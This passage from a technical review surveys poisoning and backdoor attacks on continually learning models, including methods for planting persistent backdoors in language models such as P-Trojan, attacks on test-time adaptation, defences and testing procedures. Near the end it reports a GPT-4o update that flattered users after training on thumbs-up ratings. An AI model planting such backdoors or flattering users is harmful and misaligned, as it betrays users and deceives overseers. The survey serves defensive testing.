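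When Pawlak and colleagues raised the strength of LwF's penalty, $\lambda$, from 1 to 10, the poison's damage to later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but its damage to earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1. This seems to contradict the BrainWash result, but a weak penalty also lets the model forget more of its earlier tasks on clean data, which leaves less for the poison to erase.

Pawlak and colleagues also propose a detector based on "task vectors", which describe how a task changes the model. The operator first trains the model on a task known to be clean and measures how much the average activations of each layer change. Adding these changes up layer by layer gives a line, and its slope is the threshold. If a later task produces a steeper line, the operator restores the version saved before that task and skips the data.

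At its best overall threshold, the detector caught 85% of the attacks that corrupted every class and 70% of those that corrupted half of them. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a test on about 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. If only 1% of tasks were poisoned, then in 1,000 tasks the detector would catch 7 of the 10 attacks at the lower rate and raise about 22 false alarms. About three-quarters of its alarms would therefore be false, and the model would lose a clean task each time. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector.

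### Comparing the families

| Type of learner | Damage measured | What the attacker had |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on parameters (EWC, SI) | 30 to 40 points lost on a chosen old task (Han and colleagues) | The model and all tasks' data |
| Penalty on outputs (LwF) | 18 points lost on earlier tasks, 14 on later ones (Pawlak and colleagues) | One task's data |
| Replay of stored examples (iCaRL) | Up to 62 points lost on a new class (Kluss and Bunzel) | A whole earlier class and the victim's label |
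| Generative replay | From 93% to 50% on an old task with 1% mislabelled images (Liu and Ditzler) | Some of the old task's images |
| Growing network (DER) | Up to 40 points lost on a new class (Kluss and Bunzel) | A whole earlier class and the victim's label |

These rows can't be used to rank the families, because the attacks, networks and data all differ. Even within PACOL, generative replay ran on a different network from the penalty methods. It lost the most accuracy there, but it also had the highest accuracy before the attack.

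Stored examples gave the clearest protection. When Pawlak and colleagues let a learner keep 2,000 old images, the blur harmed only the poisoned task. But they point out that the buffer was guaranteed to be clean in their set-up because the attacker poisoned only one task. The conference version of *BrainWash* also reports damage to learners that replay stored data.

An attacker can make a model forget without corrupting its replay buffer. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies an insider who can't change any image, label or parameter and only chooses which stored examples the model replays. By favouring some classes, the insider lets the model forget others. The attack lowered final accuracy for four replay methods on four benchmarks, while keeping the mix of classes within the limits an auditor might check. It isn't strictly data poisoning, but it produces the same forgetting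 score, so a tester who finds unexplained forgetting should check the replay logs as well as the data.

All of this evidence comes from small image benchmarks. In the data-poisoning studies, the digits are 28 pixels wide and the largest photographs are 84. A stream has between 5 and 20 tasks, and ResNet-18 is the largest standard network used in the attacks on penalty methods. The damage doesn't consistently grow or shrink as the benchmarks get harder. PACOL's mislabelled images greatly reduced generative replay's accuracy on digits, while at a 3% poisoning rate they reduced it by only 6 points on CIFAR-10. But blurring a whole task lowered LwF's overall accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

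## Testing whether a planted error survives later updates

Forgetting can also work against an attacker, because later training can overwrite a backdoor just as it overwrites an old task. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) reports that enough fine-tuning on new data removes backdoors, and that they fade faster with more updates and higher learning rates. But some backdoors survive, so an operator can't rely on further training to remove them.

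### Why some backdoors fade and others don't

Clean data contain no triggers, so training on them never corrects the planted error directly. It only moves the parameters that the error depends on. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on inputs with the trigger, measured against the attacker's chosen answer, and let $L_c$ be its loss on clean data. While the backdoor works, $L_b$ is low. By the same approximation as for accumulative poisoning, one clean update changes it by about

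$$-\eta\,\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients oppose each other, $L_b$ rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, a small update has little effect on the backdoor, although many updates can still gradually erase it. If they point in similar directions, clean training reinforces the backdoor.

A backdoor can therefore survive for any of these reasons:

- Later tasks barely change the parameters it depends on.
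- The gradients from later clean data reinforce it.
- The learner's own protection against forgetting, such as EWC's penalty, preserves it.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, measured how much a network's parameters change between tasks. In a small network that learned digits two at a time, the average change was 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM, which replays stored examples. Even under A-GEM, some parts of a network change little. In a ResNet-18, the weights of 200 neurons that were important for the first task changed by an average of 0.05 over the next four tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. This is probably because the tasks relied on mostly different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks.

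### How to measure persistence

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define persistence as the attack success rate after a change to the model, such as fine-tuning. For a model that keeps learning, a tester can repeat this measurement after every update:

1. Collect test inputs whose correct answer isn't the attacker's target, and add the trigger to them.
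2. Prepare three models: one with the backdoor under test, one with an ordinary backdoor that uses a fixed trigger, and one with no poison.
3. Train all three on the same later data. After each update, record the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean inputs.
4. Repeat the whole process several times.

The unpoisoned model shows how often the target answer would appear anyway. The ordinary backdoor shows whether the later training was strong enough to erase anything. If the ordinary backdoor also survives, the test provides little evidence about the backdoor of interest.

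Clean accuracy matters because a backdoor that persists in a useless model poses little threat. One of Guo and colleagues' backdoors succeeded 91% of the time on shuffled digits under generative replay, but the model's clean accuracy was only 26% to 35%, depending on the network, which was about as low as that of the unpoisoned models.

Summary scores can mislead. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides a backdoor's final success rate by its initial one. On this measure, a backdoor that rose from 49% to 55% scored 100%, while one that fell from 100% to 91% scored 91%, although the second was far more dangerous. Testers should report the success rate itself at every step.

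An operator who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can't run this test on the suspect model. But they can plant a known backdoor in a copy and measure how long it lasts under their own training schedule. That gives a lower limit on the risk, because an attacker may have designed a backdoor to last longer.

### Poison within the stream

*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) uses backdoors to give a model "false memories". The model learned five shuffled-digit tasks with EWC. The attacker wanted errors on task 1 but poisoned only later tasks, adding a small grey square to 1% of their training images and labelling those images as 0. The attacker could change the data but could not access the model's parameters.

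The table shows the final accuracy on task 1, depending on how many of its test images contained the square.

| Poisoned tasks | No test images | 10% of test images | 50% of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 98.0% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 and 5 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 90.4% |

These figures combine images with and without the trigger. The model misclassified about 61% of the triggered images when the attacker had poisoned four tasks, but only about 17% when the attacker had poisoned two. Unlike the forgetting attacks in the previous section, this attack did not impair the model's performance on ordinary images from task 1.

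Umer and colleagues argue that EWC preserves the false memory because it preserves everything the model learns. That is plausible, but these tests don't show it, because the attacker kept poisoning until the last task and no clean training followed. The results do show that a backdoor planted in one task can affect an earlier task whose data were clean.

*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) replaces the square with a frame too faint for people to see. It extends the attack to other penalty methods, generative replay and small colour photographs, and reports that poisoning 1% of one task's data can be enough, even if that task is unrelated to the target. When every task uses the same set of labels, a link between trigger and label can carry over from one task to another.

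In the version of generative replay that Umer and Polikar attack, the loss on the newest of $T$ tasks has a weight of $1/T$, and the loss on generated imitations of old data has the rest. Data from the fifth task, including any poison, therefore has a fifth of the weight at first. The poison's later effect depends on how well the generator copies it. If the generator loses the faint pattern but keeps the wrong labels, as in Kang and colleagues' attack, the same poison might cause visible forgetting instead of a hidden error.

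### Tampering with the training

Guo and colleagues planted three existing types of backdoor in the first of five tasks made from CIFAR-10. When the model was trained with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the backdoors' success rates averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks and declined as the model learned. The researchers then present two backdoors designed to last.

In the latent-task version, the attacker controls the training of one task, and the other tasks are clean. The attacker finds the neurons that matter most for that task, using the same Fisher information that EWC uses to decide which weights to protect, and builds the backdoor into them. This requires changing both the weights and the loss computation.

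In the blind-task version, the attacker never sees the data or the model but inserts malicious code into a training library that the victim uses. The code adds triggers to some examples and alters the loss on every task to penalize updates that would weaken the backdoor. Because the attacker's code is still running during the later tasks, this version doesn't test whether a backdoor survives clean training.

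Both versions need more than access to data, because someone who can only write to the stream can't rewrite the loss or choose which neurons store the error. Fendley and colleagues call attacks on the training procedure "model poisoning" to distinguish them from data poisoning. A more realistic route is for the victim to download poisoned weights or code from a public repository.

Guo and colleagues tested the latent-task and blind-task backdoors on six learners, using two networks and three image benchmarks. The learners were EWC, SI, LwF, A-GEM, generative replay and XdG, which activates different neurons for each task. The latent-task backdoor's success rate averaged about 90%, with a low of 82%. The blind-task backdoor's success rate ranged from 85% to 99%. The latent-task backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points on average, except for replay methods on the smaller network, where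 accuracy barely changed.

Another experiment supports the explanation based on stable neurons. When Guo and colleagues put the latent-task backdoor into randomly chosen neurons, it failed as soon as the model learned the second task, but in the stable neurons it lasted through all five tasks. This is better evidence than the comparison with older attacks, because those differ from the new ones in several ways at once.

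The latent-task backdoor also worked on text. A BERT language model learned to sort newsgroup posts in ten tasks, and the attacker used a baseball player's name to make it classify hockey posts as baseball. The attack's success rate averaged 93%, with a low of 85% after the final task.

### Poison planted before the stream begins

P-Trojan, an attack by Cui and colleagues, poisons a language model before its release so that it refuses to answer when a trigger appears in the prompt. The attacker can't influence what users do with the model afterwards and doesn't know which tasks they will train it on.

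The attacker searches for a trigger whose gradient resembles that of an ordinary clean task, here judging the sentiment of film reviews. Users then fine-tune the model in two rounds. The first uses clean sentiment data, as a user might to remove a suspected backdoor. The second uses programming and maths problems and some replayed sentiment data. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage for two of the three models.

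| Model and backdoor | At release | After clean sentiment data | After code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trigger optimised only for initial success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, ordinary trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, trigger optimised only for initial success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
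| LLaMA3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the success rates are whole percentages, which suggests that each was measured on about 100 test prompts. A perfect score on 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate as low as 97%, so the planted error could have been fading slowly without the tests detecting it.

Replay can preserve a backdoor even when the replay buffer contains no poisoned examples. When the Qwen model's second round included no sentiment data, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean sentiment prompts fell to 81%. With replay of clean examples, the figures were 100% and 88%. Freezing part of the model also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but the model then solved only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% with replay.

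The attack could lower maths accuracy. After both rounds with replay, the poisoned Qwen model solved 41% of the maths problems, while an unpoisoned one solved 59%. A user who trained both would notice the difference, but few users have a clean copy to compare. When the rounds came in the opposite order, maths accuracy was about 58% and the backdoor still worked on 98% of prompts.

Cui and colleagues attribute P-Trojan's persistence to the similarity between its poisoned gradients and the clean ones. In a smaller Qwen model, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Training on clean sentiment data reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%.

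But a similarity of 0.20 is still positive. By the approximation above, small clean updates should have slightly reinforced the ordinary backdoor, and it faded anyway. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues compared gradients only at the model's last layer. Another is the size of the updates. The paper's own upper limit on the backdoor's loss after an update of size $\Delta$ has the form

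$$L_b + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - c\,\Delta\cos\varphi$$

where $\cos\varphi$ is the similarity and $\beta$ and $c$ are constants. The limit stays at or below the old loss only if $\Delta$ is at most $2c\cos\varphi/\beta$. Tripling the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60 triples the size of update that the backdoor is guaranteed to survive, but a large enough update could still erase it.

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to graphs, which are networks of linked items, such as research papers that cite each other. A graph neural network classifies each item using information from its neighbours. The trigger is a small group of extra items linked to the target. The attacker optimises this group so that its gradient matches the clean task's and its effect stays consistent as information passes through the network.

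The attacker controls all the training on the first task, including the loss, and takes no part in later training. The attacker is therefore in much the same position as someone who supplies a poisoned model before the stream begins, although this poison arrives in the stream's first task.

The table shows success rates after 35 tasks on a citation network, for a learner that replays stored summaries of old data. Each task has two classes. In the easier test, the model is given the task each input belongs to and chooses between that task's two classes. In the harder test, it chooses among all 70 classes.

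| Attack | Two possible answers | 70 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight existing graph backdoors | 50% to 55% | 3% |
| Latent-task backdoor, adapted to graphs | 83% | 3% |
| P-Trojan, adapted to graphs | 89% | 68% |
| BadGCL | 99% | 99% |

The middle column probably overstates how well the older backdoors survived. Li and colleagues' definition of success doesn't exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. If the test set contained equal numbers from both classes, an accurate unpoisoned model would score about 50% by this definition. The paper doesn't report the unpoisoned model's score, so the right column is better evidence.

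The comparison between attacks is also less fair than it looks. In the harder test, clean accuracy was 78% both without poison and with BadGCL, but 59% with P-Trojan, 39% with the latent-task backdoor and 14% to 19% with the eight older attacks. That much general damage is odd when only a small part of one task in 35 was poisoned, and the adapted attacks may have been a poor fit for these learners.

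BadGCL lasted longest in a learner that gives each task its own parameters. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% on every benchmark because training on later tasks never changed the parameters that held the backdoor. Separating parameters this way keeps the learner from forgetting earlier tasks, but it also stops later clean data from removing a planted error.

An attacker who can only supply data may find it much harder to make a backdoor last. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, a second stage of training on clean data suppressed a backdoor planted in the first. A backdoor planted through poisoned examples with an optimised trigger might last longer, since P-Trojan uses ordinary fine-tuning to plant its backdoor once it has found the trigger. Cui and colleagues didn't test an attacker who supplies such examples to someone else's training run.

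### Defences against persistent backdoors

Guo and colleagues tested two defences against the latent-task backdoor under LwF. Li and colleagues tested five defences against BadGCL on the citation network. The BadGCL figures are for the harder test, which has 70 possible answers.

| Attack and defence | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-task: SentiNet looks for image regions that dominate the answer | 90%, 89.5% | 83%, 81% |
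| Latent-task: I-BAU searches for small input changes that cause errors, then corrects the model | 90%, 88% | 83%, 79% |
| BadGCL: AGNNCert takes a vote over parts of the graph | 98.7%, 98.5% | 77.9%, 77.8% |
| BadGCL: AACL trains on decoy triggers with correct labels | 98.7%, 96.3% | 77.9%, 74.6% |
| BadGCL: OD filters out unusual items | 98.7%, 95.6% | 77.9%, 76.6% |
| BadGCL: RIGBD removes links at random and looks for unstable answers | 98.7%, 94.2% | 77.9%, 75.2% |
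| BadGCL: A²GBD alters links and features around suspicious items | 98.7%, 89.4% | 77.9%, 68.9% |

Guo and colleagues' attacker knew about both defences and added a term to the training loss to evade each one, so the results don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who hadn't prepared for them. BadGCL also limits how densely the trigger's items link to each other, which makes the trigger look more like ordinary data. Without that limit, RIGBD cut the attack's success rate to 70%.

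Four of the defences against BadGCL acted on the data or training of the first task, which the attacker is assumed to control, so a victim who receives the finished model couldn't use them this way. The victim could apply AGNNCert to a finished model, but it had almost no effect.

Cui and colleagues tested BadActs, a detector that examines the model's internal activations. It caught 99% of the prompts containing P-Trojan's trigger but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would flag about 100 clean prompts for each one with the trigger. It may still help select prompts for a slower check, but blocking prompts doesn't remove the backdoor from the model.

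### The number and variety of later updates

More updates usually weaken a backdoor, but sometimes too slowly for a short test to detect. When Guo and colleagues started the latent-task attack at different points in the stream, its success rate fell by an average of less than 2 percentage points per task over five tasks, and less than 1.4 points over ten. If a backdoor lost 2% of its remaining success rate with each update, it would keep about 90% of its original rate after five updates but only about half after 34. A model on Cursor's five-hour cycle could go through 34 updates in about a week, so a test for such a system needs to cover dozens of updates.

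BadGCL's tests are longer, with 20 to 35 tasks, and its success rate never fell by more than 6 points. But Li and colleagues' theoretical limit on the backdoor's loss rises with the total size of the later updates, so the limit doesn't rule out the backdoor eventually fading. Cui and colleagues tested P-Trojan over only two rounds of fine-tuning, too few to tell how long it would last in a language model that updates continually.

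The effect of varied later training on a planted error depends on how the learner keeps its old skills. Code and maths training weakened P-Trojan only when the user left out the old sentiment data. Changing the order of tasks had little effect on BadGCL. When Li and colleagues shuffled the whole sequence on a dataset of Reddit posts, so that a different task was poisoned each time, BadGCL's average success rate was still 93% in the harder test.

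The wider evidence on language models is mixed. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning, 23 of which dealt with persistence after further training. Fine-tuning on clean data removed a backdoor triggered by headlines about future events and weakened another triggered by the tone of a text. But backdoors survived such fine-tuning in many other studies, including some on code generation and on methods that train only a small part of the model.

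A low success rate may also not be permanent. In Cui and colleagues' tests on the Qwen model, the success rate of the trigger optimised only for initial success rose from 4% to 17% during the second round, without any new poison. BadGCL became stronger when Li and colleagues replaced a later task with the first one. They call this a benign revisit but also describe the repeated task as poisoned, so some of the original poison may have returned with it. Testers should therefore keep their triggered inputs after a backdoor seems to have disappeared, and run them again whenever the model trains on old data.

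## Assessing models that adapt to unlabelled inputs during use

Some models keep learning from the unlabelled inputs they classify, a process researchers call test-time adaptation. It helps a model cope with conditions that its training data didn't cover, such as fog or a different camera. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that classified 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but only 19% after a severe change in contrast. After it had adapted to 40 batches of the altered images, it got 84% right. Gains like this give an operator good reason to accept some risk, so the operator should compare an adapting model under attack with one that never adapts.

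### How a model adapts without labels

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. Each layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from a feature value $z$ and divides the result by a standard deviation $\sigma$. Usually $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. The simplest kind of adaptation recalculates them from each new batch of inputs. For example, this re-centres the features of a batch of foggy images.

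TENT, short for test entropy minimisation, also adjusts the scale and shift that these layers apply afterwards. It looks for adjustments that make the model's predictions more confident, which means lowering their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. The entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes have the same probability. The formula does not use the correct class.

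Suppose a model tells cats from dogs. It gives each image a score $s = x + b$, where $x$ depends on the image and $b$ is an adjustable bias that starts at 0. The probability of "cat" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. One step of entropy minimisation changes the bias by

$$\eta\, s\, p\,(1-p)$$

which is positive whenever the model leans towards "cat". Now a picture of a dog arrives with $x = 0.4$, so the model wrongly gives "cat" a probability of 60%. With $\eta = 1$, the update raises $b$ to about 0.1 and the model's confidence in its mistake to 62%. After ten such pictures the confidence is 90% and $b$ is 1.78. By then the model also mislabels any dog that it used to recognise with less than about 85% confidence. Clean pictures of those dogs push $b$ up further still, because the model now leans towards "cat" for them too.

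Inputs in the same batch can also affect each other directly, through normalisation. Suppose the model labels an image "cat" when a certain feature is above the batch mean. Nine legitimate images average 2 on this feature, and one of them has a value of 2.5, so the model labels it "cat". If an attacker submits a tenth image with a value of 12, the mean rises to 3 and the model labels the image at 2.5 "dog", although nobody has altered that image.

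When the model recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every batch, the attacker's influence on them ends with that batch, whereas a change to $b$ persists and affects later inputs.

### Malicious inputs in a shared batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked models that process images in batches of 200. Their attacker knew the model's current weights and could see everyone else's images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the model give one particular image a chosen wrong label without changing that image. The table shows how often this worked on corrupted versions of three photograph collections. Each range covers six adaptation methods, including TENT and plain recalculation of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

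| Malicious share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% to 26% | 26% to 47% | 93% to 99% |
| 10% | 46% to 55% | 72% to 94% | 100% |
| 20% | 83% to 93% | 100% | – |

Plain recalculation was generally the most vulnerable method, because the attack targeted only the normalisation and did not account for weight updates. These results therefore mostly measure the effect that does not last beyond the batch.

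On ImageNet-C, the attack needed 10 malicious images to succeed nearly every time when the attacker could give them any valid pixel values, and 32 when the changes had to be too small to see easily. An attacker could also worsen predictions for the whole batch. When 10% of the images were malicious, TENT's error rate on the benign ImageNet-C images rose from 45% to 75%.

Wu and colleagues defended against the attack by taking 60% of the normalisation statistics from the training data, which the attacker can't change, and using a network trained to resist altered images. Together, these measures cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C to about 20% when 10% of the batch was malicious, though the attack could still succeed with a larger malicious share.

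### Poison that affects later inputs

Cong and colleagues studied the lasting effect. Their attacker knows which adaptation method the model uses and has data similar to the model's training data, but doesn't know its architecture or weights and never sees its outputs. The attacker designs images using a substitute model and submits them, but doesn't control when they arrive.

They attacked four methods: TENT; RPL, which uses a loss less sensitive to wrong guesses; DUA, which keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics; and test-time training (TTT), which trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

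Ten poisoned images cut a DUA model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76% to 42%. The poisoned images were ordinary images with random noise added. DUA uses the same update rule as the running mean discussed earlier, with a rate that starts near 10% and falls to about 0.5%, so the first ten images make up more than half of the average.

TENT was much harder to shift. Forty poisoned batches (8,000 images) lowered its accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images by 12.5 percentage points and lowered RPL's accuracy by 7.7 points.

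The attacks also did less damage when poisoned and clean inputs arrived in random order. TTT's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 93.4% without poison, 88.5% when half the stream was poisoned and 86.6% when 80% was. For TENT, poisoning 20% of the inputs lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on ordinary images and 11.6 on images with altered contrast.

Later clean inputs could undo most of the harm. On blurred images, a DUA model that received 500 poisoned images and then 500 clean ones reached 66.2% accuracy, almost the same as after only 50 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. In the opposite order, accuracy was 44.4%, below the 58.1% of a model that never adapted. The model recovers because, at a rate of 0.5%, 500 clean images shrink a shift in the running average by about 92%.

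Cong and colleagues saw similar recovery with the other three methods, but models may not recover after a more severe attack. In the cat-and-dog example, clean pictures of dogs made the error worse once the bias had moved far enough. The recovery tests also used clean images with the same type of corruption as the test images. In a separate test, adapting to clean images with a different corruption sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

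### Stricter limits on the attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that these studies overstate the danger. They object to four assumptions:

- The attacker can read the weights of a model that changes constantly on someone else's server.
- The attacker can see other users' inputs.
- The attacker can query the model repeatedly while designing the poison, without those queries counting towards the budget.
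- All the poison arrives before any honest input.

The first three apply mainly to Wu and colleagues and the last to Cong and colleagues, though the latter also tested poison mixed into the stream.

Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's original weights, which are often public, but otherwise sees only the model's answers to the attacker's queries. The attacker trains a local copy to imitate those answers and uses it to design the poisoned images. These images must produce internal features similar to those of clean images, so that what the model learns from them also affects how it handles clean images.

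The attack has two versions. The high-entropy version makes the model unsure and also steers it away from the correct class, because an unsure model might still lean towards the right answer and reinforce it. The low-entropy version makes the model confident in a wrong class, which gets past learners that skip uncertain inputs.

The table shows error rates on unpoisoned CIFAR-10-C images. A model that never adapted had an error rate of 43.8%. EATA and SAR skip uncertain inputs and add other protections against harmful updates. CoTTA averages its weights over time, compares predictions on altered copies of each image, and randomly resets some weights to their original values.

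| Attack | TENT | EATA | SAR | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 18.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, under the new limits | 26.0% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| Cong and colleagues, under the new limits | 33.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% | 16.6% |
| Su and colleagues, low-entropy | 54.1% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 18.1% |
| Su and colleagues, high-entropy | 73.9% | 29.7% | 24.6% | 17.5% |

Su and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation is more robust than people had believed. This fairly describes CoTTA but not TENT, which ended up far worse than no adaptation. The attacker's budget was also large for a study of realistic attacks. The attacker poisoned half the stream and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, which people would probably notice.

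Whether adaptation lowers the error rate depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-C, TENT's error rate under the strongest attack was 78%, still slightly better than the 82% of a model that never adapted. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT's error rate was 60% even without an attack, compared with 46% for no adaptation. This is probably partly because TENT reinforced the model's wrong predictions, so an operator should test whether adaptation itself does harm before considering attackers.

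Keeping the current weights secret gave little protection, because the attacker's copy worked almost as well as the real model for designing attacks. EATA's error rate was 45% when the attacker designed the low-entropy attack on the copy, compared with 23% on the original weights. The attacker trains the copy on the probabilities the model returns, so returning only a label should make the model harder to copy.

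Su and colleagues then added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. Each row of the table includes the defences above it.

| Defence added | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Skip inputs on which the model is unsure | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Require consistent predictions on altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Average the weights over time | 20.2% | 19.8% |

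Skipping uncertain inputs helped mainly against the high-entropy attack, as expected. Randomly resetting weights helped when used alone but added nothing to the full combination. The attacker hadn't designed the poison to get past all of these defences together, so the last row is an optimistic estimate.

### What the disagreement turns on

These results differ largely because Wu and colleagues' tests mix the attacker's inputs with honest ones in the same batch, while Su and colleagues' tests put the poison in separate batches between the honest ones. Sharing a batch lets the attacker distort the normalisation of a known set of images. With separate batches, the attacker can do harm only through lasting changes to the model, which would explain why Wu and colleagues' attack did so little in Su and colleagues' tests, even with half the stream poisoned.

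It also matters whether the attacker knows the correct labels. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated Wu and colleagues' attack on overall accuracy with 20% of each batch malicious. When the attacker had the true labels, the attack raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 33.6%. When the attacker had to use the model's predictions as labels, the error rate was only 20.7%.

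Rifat and colleagues then designed an attack that needs no labels. It disrupts the way the network groups images by class and raised the error rate to 38.0%, or to 36.0% when the attacker knew only the original weights. With only 5% of the batch malicious, the error rate was 24.8%. So an attacker needs neither the true labels nor the current weights. But this attacker still designs the poison using the other images in the batch, a method that Su and colleagues rule out.

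An operator can test both effects separately by classifying a fixed set of honest inputs on their own, then in batches that also contain hostile inputs, and finally on their own again after the hostile inputs have stopped. The second result shows the harm within a batch, and the third shows the lasting harm. Keeping different users' inputs in separate batches stops the harm within a batch from spreading between users. Restoring the original weights and statistics after each batch stops lasting harm from building up, but the model also loses whatever it learned from honest inputs.

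### Attacks and defences from 2026

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) shows that an attacker whose inputs share a batch with other users' inputs doesn't need to see those other inputs. The attacker knows the model's original weights but not the adaptation method, and prepares the malicious inputs by simulating many random batches from their own data. As with a backdoor, the goal is to make the model give a chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, such as a patch on an object. Across five adaptation methods and two triggers, the attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attack, the model gave the chosen answer less than 4% of the time.

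Earlier attacks of this kind made the model predict the target class suspiciously often, while this one left the overall mix of predictions almost unchanged. An operator might still notice the attack by tracking predictions on altered copies of ordinary images, which became less like those of an unattacked model. The attack works when the triggered input is in the same batch as the malicious ones, but this doesn't show that the planted error would persist in later batches.

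Several existing defences did poorly:

- Skipping uncertain inputs failed because the model was even more confident about the malicious inputs than about honest ones.
- Normalising by the median instead of the mean left the success rate at around 80%. A median would ignore the single image at 12 in the earlier example, but this attack shifts the statistics in ways that also affect the median.
- CoTTA, which averages its weights, cut the success rate to 13%. It rose again to 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious inputs.

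Su and colleagues' most successful defences may be weaker than they first appeared, because a simple change to the attack recovered much of its effect.

In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) propose a defence that makes several blurred or filtered copies of each input. It compares the network's internal features for the copies and the original, discards the version that agrees least with the rest, and adapts on a weighted average of the remaining predictions. They report better resistance to malicious images on three benchmarks, with competitive accuracy on clean data. However, their attacker prepares the malicious images in advance on a different model. The defence relies on blurring to weaken the attack, so images designed to survive blurring would be a harder test.

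*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends these ideas from a single shared image classifier to devices that each personalise a shared model during use. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* found that updating language models on their users' queries weakened the models' safety behaviour.

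## Assessing language models and agents that learn from users

Users can change a language model's later behaviour in two ways. First, a provider may collect users' ratings and periodically retrain the model on them, which changes the weights and therefore the answers everyone gets. Second, an agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks) may keep notes on past tasks and read them before new ones. Its weights stay fixed, but anyone who can influence the notes can influence what the agent does next.

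### What companies do with ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on example answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers. Several reward signals score these answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

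On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

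No attacker was involved, so this is evidence that ordinary ratings can move a deployed model in a direction its developer doesn't want. The ratings' contribution is uncertain because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. A trial that counts thumbs-up ratings is a poor way to find a fault that raises those ratings. The same problem would arise if an attacker's votes counted in both the training and the trial.

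*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta also trained a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on its users' feedback to produce BlenderBot 3x. A classifier labelled about a quarter of the conversations adversarial or toxic. Even so, human judges rated 94% of the new version's responses as good, compared with 85% for the old one. A provider that did not train on user feedback, in order to avoid poisoning, would therefore miss out on this kind of improvement.

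### How a vote changes the weights

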